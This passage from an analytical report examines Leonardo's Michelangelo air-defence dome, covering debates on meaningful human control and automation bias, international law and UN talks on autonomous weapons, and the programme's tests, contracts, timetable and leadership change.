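Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined several of these incidents in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a report for the campaign group Drone Wars UK and the University of Southern Denmark. They argue that air defence has already reduced human control to little more than a formality. As engineers automated detection, tracking and weapon selection over several decades, operators went from actively controlling the systems to supervising them. Bode and Watts argue that operators need three things to exercise real control: an understanding of how the system reaches its results, enough knowledge of the situation to question those results, and time to do so. Operators of modern systems often lack all three but are still held responsible for the outcome. Bode and Watts add that states have made this weak form of control normal through practice, without ever openly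 agreeing to it.

Their argument is now regularly cited in academic work on autonomous weapons, and Bode developed it further in 2023. Merel Ekelhof offered a competing view in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argued that it is a mistake to look for control only at the moment of firing, because armed forces also exercise it earlier, when they draw protected air corridors, write identification criteria and decide which weapons may fire freely. On this view, a Patriot crew with one minute to decide is the last part of a longer process. The two views are partly compatible, but they lead to different demands. Ekelhof's approach would focus on who writes Michelangelo's settings, and Bode and Watts's on what the operator can still question once an attack begins.

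The accidents do not prove that human control is always a formality. The crew of the Vincennes exercised a great deal of control, but did so badly. Accident studies also leave out the engagements in which an operator noticed an error and held fire, so they cannot show how often supervision works.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, provide some of the missing evidence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with very little experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off as knowledge increased. The result suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse at catching errors, although the participants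 were members of the public at a screen rather than trained crews under attack.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, compares Patriot with Aegis. The US Army had relied more on automatic operation, while the Navy had kept Aegis crews more closely involved. The paper treats training and doctrine, alongside software design, as important causes of automation bias. If Italian doctrine sets Michelangelo's configuration, Leonardo cannot solve this problem alone.

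Human approval can also let real threats through. Suppose that in an attack with 1,000 tracks, the software correctly labels 990 threats but wrongly labels 10 harmless objects as hostile. An operator who catches half the errors saves 5 harmless objects. If the same operator, in a hurry, wrongly refuses 2% of the correct engagements, about 20 threats go unchallenged. Whether the check is worth having depends on what the 5 objects are. Few commanders would accept 20 more drone strikes to save 5 birds, but most would accept them to save 5 airliners.

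### A defence against drones, or against people

The case for automation is strongest against drones and missiles, which come quickly, in large numbers and with nobody on board. If the software identifies the target correctly, the interception kills no one, except perhaps through falling debris, while a delay may kill many people on the ground. Most defenders would accept automatic guns under these conditions, at least in a zone closed to other aircraft.

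Leonardo also includes ships, submarines and ground forces as targets, and unlike drones, these usually have people in them. Speed is also a weaker reason to automate the decision to fire on them, because a warship at 30 knots needs about 11 minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and ground vehicles are rarely faster for long. The missiles they launch may justify an automatic response, but an officer usually has time to decide whether to fire on the ship itself. One command module may well coordinate both tasks, but an approval rule designed for drones would be a poor one for firing on a frigate with 150 sailors.

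The dome's predictive algorithms make the distinction more important. Projecting the path of a missile already in flight raises no new difficulty, but Leonardo also speaks of neutralising hostile platforms "before they can pose a security risk". Software that inferred a coming attack from a ship's movements would be estimating intent, which nobody can check against a measurement until the attack happens. Such an estimate would be a good reason to send a patrol to look, but firing on the ship because of it would risk starting the fight that the shot was supposed to prevent.

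The company also offers the dome for ports, airports, urban areas and major events, where many civilians are present. It would often operate there in peacetime, when most unidentified objects are harmless. An automatic mode could therefore be reckless at such sites even if it is tolerable over a closed military zone.

Almost none of the published ethical criticism concerns Michelangelo itself, and the studies of accidents and automation bias deal with other systems. The main ethical statement about the project comes from Cingolani, who said at the launch, "We won't use unethical AI. Our adversaries don't care." He added that Western societies need these technologies if they want to respect their ethical rules, but he did not define unethical AI. An enemy's lack of scruples is a good reason to build an effective defence, but it doesn't determine which shots a person should approve.

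### The rules that apply

The law of armed conflict covers air defence as well as offensive strikes. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Italy has ratified, defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 36 requires states to review the legality of new weapons. None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve each shot. The limits are stricter outside armed conflict, and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

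The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI and mentions automation bias, but it adds little here because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption might not cover a police force that used Michelangelo to protect a public event. Italy's 2025 AI law also excludes the armed forces' defence activities, but requires them to respect constitutional rights.

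In the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, Italy has supported limits on such weapons but tried to keep automatic air defences out of the definition. Italy defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. In September 2025 the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, in *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2025), asked negotiators to delete the words "to damage or destroy objects" from the draft to remove doubt about automatic defences against missiles and drones. By March 2026 Italy preferred to leave exclusions of specific weapons to later negotiations, according to the mission's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2026).

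Italy has also called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a matter "of utmost importance". At the same March session, its Permanent Mission to the Conference on Disarmament backed a requirement for human intervention when a mission's parameters change significantly. Italy's definition would exclude any Michelangelo mode in which an officer approves each engagement. A supervised mode that fires only at drones would meet the functional test, though Italy wanted to exempt such defences. The same mode aimed at crewed ships would fall inside the definition. Switching from drones to crewed ships during an attack also seems like the sort of change that should require human intervention.

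Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It wants the rest used only against military objects, in situations without civilians, and under effective human supervision. The condition about civilians would be hard to meet for a dome over Italian cities. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain. In November it warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

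States made some progress before that warning. On 4 September the UN group of experts adopted the report of its sessions since 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Italy's Permanent Mission to the Conference on Disarmament called the agreed elements of a possible instrument an "important achievement" in *Preparatory Committee of the Seventh Review Conference* (2026). But the review conference that ended on 21 November did not start negotiations on a treaty. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a stronger text. Leonardo plans to have the first version of Michelangelo ready by the end of 2027, so the Italian forces will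 probably have to write its firing rules before any such accord exists.

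## Tests, contracts and timetable

In the year after it presented Michelangelo, Leonardo announced a successful missile launch and an order for radars as milestones for the programme. It did not mention MC5 in either announcement. It also promised a field trial in Ukraine by the end of 2026, but there was no public sign by 5 December that the trial had begun.

### The launch of 3 December 2025

Six days after the presentation in Rome, the Italian version of SAMP/T NG made its first launch in qualification, the series of tests a weapon must pass before the armed forces accept it. According to Leonardo, the battery's Kronos radar tracked a target and guided the missile to intercept it at a distance that SAMP/T had never reached in land trials. Leonardo did not give the distance or the type of target in its announcement.

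The launch was a good result for the middle layer of the dome, since the network's usefulness depends on its missiles. But it tested a traditional kill chain rather than a network. A test of MC5 would need at least two radars whose data the module could combine, or two launchers it could choose between. France and Italy had also been developing SAMP/T NG for years before Leonardo announced Michelangelo, and would have tested it anyway.

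Leonardo nevertheless presented the launch as the dome's "first achievement". It also cited its radars' results in two international missile defence exercises, Formidable Shield and Pacific Dragon, held before the project was public. In the trade press, Army Recognition's *Italy to deploy Michelangelo air defense system in Ukraine* links to an article whose headline credits "Italy's new Michelangelo air defence system" with its first long-range interception, although no such system existed yet.

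### Four radars for the defence ministry

Later that December Leonardo signed a contract with TELEDIFE, the Italian defence ministry's directorate for information technology and advanced technologies. The contract covers the four long-range GBR and MLRR radars, which are meant to give early warning of ballistic missiles. Leonardo did not publish its value, the delivery dates or how many of the four radars are of each type. In November Leonardo's representatives had told Peruzzi that the GBR would be ready by 2029.

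The contract is the firmest commitment any government has made to a part of the dome. However, it pays for development as well as delivery, so Leonardo still has to finish the radars the ministry has ordered. The company was therefore premature in calling Italy "the first European country featuring national integrated air and missile defence capabilities" against long-range threats. Germany had put the first part of its Israeli-made Arrow 3 system into service earlier the same month, so even once the radars work, the claim will hold only if "national" means home-built.

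The radars would also be useful to Italy without Michelangelo. Peruzzi reported that the ministry already had a requirement for this kind of missile defence radar, and a GBR could warn existing batteries over existing data links.

### Promised dates

Leonardo gave its first timetable at the launch in November 2025 and a longer one in March 2026, when Cingolani presented the company's industrial plan to investors.

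| Step | Promised date | Source and date of promise | What has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone version for Italy | End of 2027 | Peruzzi, November 2025 | No change announced |
| GBR radar ready | By 2029 | Peruzzi, November 2025 | No change announced |
| New systems | About two years after the first version, so around the end of 2029 | Peruzzi, November 2025 | Next-generation sensors and effectors now due by the end of 2030 |
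| Federation with allies | In a "four-year timeframe" | Peruzzi, November 2025 | Full NATO and EU integration now due by the end of 2030 |
| Trial in Ukraine | By the end of 2026 | Breaking Defense, March 2026 | Narrowed to November in May, then back to the end of the year in July |
| NATO trials | 2027 | Breaking Defense, March 2026 | No change announced |
| Two Space Guardian launches | 2028 and 2029 | Breaking Defense, March 2026 | Another report of the same briefing gives the end of 2027 and 2028 |

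The new sensors and weapons appear to have been delayed by about a year, if the two timetables refer to the same equipment. The new date for cooperation with allies is a year later than first planned if the four years ran from the launch to late 2029, but a year earlier if they ran from the first Italian version to late 2031. Leonardo has also changed its promise from full integration with NATO and the EU to links with a few interested countries, which would be much easier.

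Reports conflict on the satellite launch dates, but they don't show a delay. isstracker.pl's *Ukraine will host first test for Leonardos Michelangelo security dome* (2026), a repost of a SpaceNews article, covers the same March briefing as Breaking Defense but puts the launches at the end of 2027 and in 2028, with full operation in 2029. In July Mariani said that the company had booked the first launch for 2027-2028 and the second for about a year later, which is consistent with both reports.

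Another difficulty is that Leonardo may have to run its trials without the GBR, which may not be ready until 2029. It plans to test Michelangelo against ballistic missiles in the NATO trials and to hold a separate trial of command and control in 2027. The Italian version due at the end of 2027 covers only the dead zone, so the ballistic missile trials will probably have to rely on radars already in use, such as the Kronos, or on those of allies. They could still be a serious test of MC5, but not of the long-range warning that gives commanders most of their time to decide.

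### The trial in Ukraine

On 12 March 2026, Cingolani announced a trial in Ukraine that was not in the timetable Leonardo gave in November 2025. He said that the first component of the dome was "under construction for our friends in Ukraine", and that Leonardo would deliver it before the end of the year and test it "in a real environment". He declined to give details but called the plan "kind of proof that it's a very effective approach", Breaking Defense reported. Ukraine's willingness to host a trial suggests that it sees a possible use for the equipment, but can't show that the equipment works, because Leonardo was still building it.

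FlightGlobal also quoted Cingolani as saying that threats were changing "on a monthly basis" and that Leonardo would do the same. Fast updates would suit the war in Ukraine, where both sides keep modifying their drones. But engineers have to retest software that assigns weapons whenever they change it, and a month is a short time for that.

At his farewell press conference on 6 May, Cingolani was more specific, saying that the test would take place in November, against drone attacks. Mariani has not repeated that month in his public statements. On 31 July he told investors that Leonardo planned to hold the test by the end of 2026 (Fiorenza, 2026, *Leonardo plans to test Michelangelo Dome in Ukraine and expects AFV contracts*). In a September interview that Analisi Difesa summarised, he said Leonardo would set up a test phase in Ukraine late in the year. It would concern drone defence, which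 he called a fundamental part of the shield but not the only one.

No trial was publicly reported in November. This doesn't mean that the trial failed or was late. On 5 December, Mariani's deadline was still almost four weeks away, and a country at war has good reasons to hide where a new air defence system is and how well it performs.

Army Recognition called the plan a "combat test", but Defence24 pointed out that Leonardo has not said the equipment will see combat. Cingolani's "real environment" could mean a defended Ukrainian city, or a test range where crews shoot at their own target drones. Only a deployment in a city would test the equipment against an enemy that changes its tactics in response.

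Leonardo has not disclosed exactly what equipment it will use in the trial. If it brings only its own radars and guns, the trial will be another test of components, showing whether they can shoot down drones. If MC5 links them to the Soviet-designed and Western systems that Ukraine already uses, the trial will be the first real test of the idea behind Michelangelo. Even then, success against drones would not test the defence against ballistic missiles, the satellites or the sharing of data between countries.

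Leonardo has set up a wholly owned subsidiary in Kyiv, Leonardo Ukraine, which was registered on 20 May 2026. Its listed activities include research, software development, communications equipment and the maintenance of electronic systems. Euronews' *Leonardo opens Ukraine branch* (2026) linked the subsidiary to drones, battlefield data for AI and the Michelangelo tests, but it is formally separate from the trial, and Leonardo has not said that it will manage or support the trial. Defence24 found no announced Ukrainian partners, factories or joint programmes.

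The subsidiary could still be useful to the dome. It lets Leonardo hire Ukrainian engineers and sign contracts locally, and Mariani has said he is considering cooperation with Ukraine's drone industry. Recordings of real mass attacks would also help test data fusion, since it is hard to invent realistic examples of hundreds of drones flying close together under jamming.

### Interest, forecasts and orders

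Cingolani said in March that 20 countries had expressed interest in ordering Michelangelo. He did not name them, and expressions of interest are not binding.

Leonardo's larger commercial claim is that the dome should open up new "business opportunities" worth 21 billion euros by 2035. Its *2026-2030 Industrial Plan Update* (2026) places 6 billion of this between 2026 and 2030 and 15 billion between 2031 and 2035, so more than 70% of the total falls after the plan ends. The estimate also covers much more than MC5, as it includes electronics, cyber security, drones, aeroplanes, helicopters, computing and satellites. A helicopter sale could presumably count if Leonardo decided that the dome had helped to win the customer, but the company has not explained how it would decide this. According to the update's disclaimer, such forecasts depend on, among other things, government awards and the availability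 of government funding.

Leonardo's plan already includes the 6 billion, which would be about 4% of the 142 billion euros of orders it forecasts over the same five years. Quartr's *Leonardo (LDO) Investor Update summary* (2026), an automated digest of the March presentation, describes the 6 billion as orders and gives 3.5 billion of related revenue by 2030. It also describes a service business in which customers keep paying for updates, cyber security and integration. This would make sense for a software module, but it would also tie a country's air defence to one supplier for as long as the module was in use.

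Orders for Leonardo's other products are growing quickly. The company took 16.3 billion euros of orders in the first half of 2026, up from 11.2 billion a year earlier, and *AW149, M-346, and air-defence orders contribute to Leonardo H1 2026 growth* (Barton, 2026) lists air defence equipment among the reasons. *Leonardo supera i 60 miliardi di ordini in portafoglio* (De Pieri, 2026) reports that orders had reached 23.3 billion by the end of September, including 11.1 billion for defence electronics, the business that leads work on the dome. The article mentions no order for MC5 or for the dome as a whole. Mariani referred to Michelangelo as one of several strategic initiatives, alongside the GCAP fighter programme and joint ventures with the German company Rheinmetall and the Turkish drone maker Baykar.

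Leonardo began development with its own money. Peruzzi said some capabilities would need further funding and pointed to the European Commission's support for defence investment. In March Cingolani told investors that the electronics division's plan included a budget for MC5, but did not disclose the amount. The Italian state is paying for the four radars and the defence ministry's own satellites, which are part of the wider architecture. No government appears to have announced a contract for MC5 itself. Without one, the module has no public specification to meet, and Leonardo has no customer who could penalise it for missing its dates.

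### From Cingolani to Mariani

The government decided in April not to give Cingolani a second term. According to Kington, some experts suggested he had lost favour because he did not seem to prioritise the mass production of munitions and hardware. The same criticism could be made of Michelangelo, which adds no interceptors. In May, Cingolani warned his successor that the strategy was "built, capitalized and contracted" and that deviating from it could harm the company. For the dome, "contracted" was an overstatement, because the contract that Leonardo had announced as a milestone covered only radars.

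Mariani, who had effectively been Cingolani's number two before moving to MBDA's Italian business in 2025, kept the project. At the Farnborough air show in July he said that Michelangelo and the satellite constellation would suffer no delays and would speed up where possible, according to the Italian news agency Radiocor (2026). Aviation Week's *Leonardo’s CEO Backs Michelangelo Dome, LEO Constellation* (2026) reported the same pledge. In November he stressed that Leonardo needed to turn its order book into more production and faster deliveries, which partly answers Cingolani's critics.

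Mariani's clearest change was to bring MBDA into the programme. Cingolani had offered customers MBDA's missiles as part of a package, but Mariani wants MBDA to take part in the work, which he expects to shorten development. MBDA knows how its missiles perform against different targets, and MC5 needs that information to match missiles to targets well. But SkyDefender also uses MBDA's missiles, so MBDA has reason not to favour one network over another.

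Cingolani also complained that three years was too short a term for an industry with such long projects, and proposed five. If Mariani serves a normal three-year term, it will end in spring 2029, more than a year and a half before Leonardo's deadline for fully integrating the dome with NATO and the EU.
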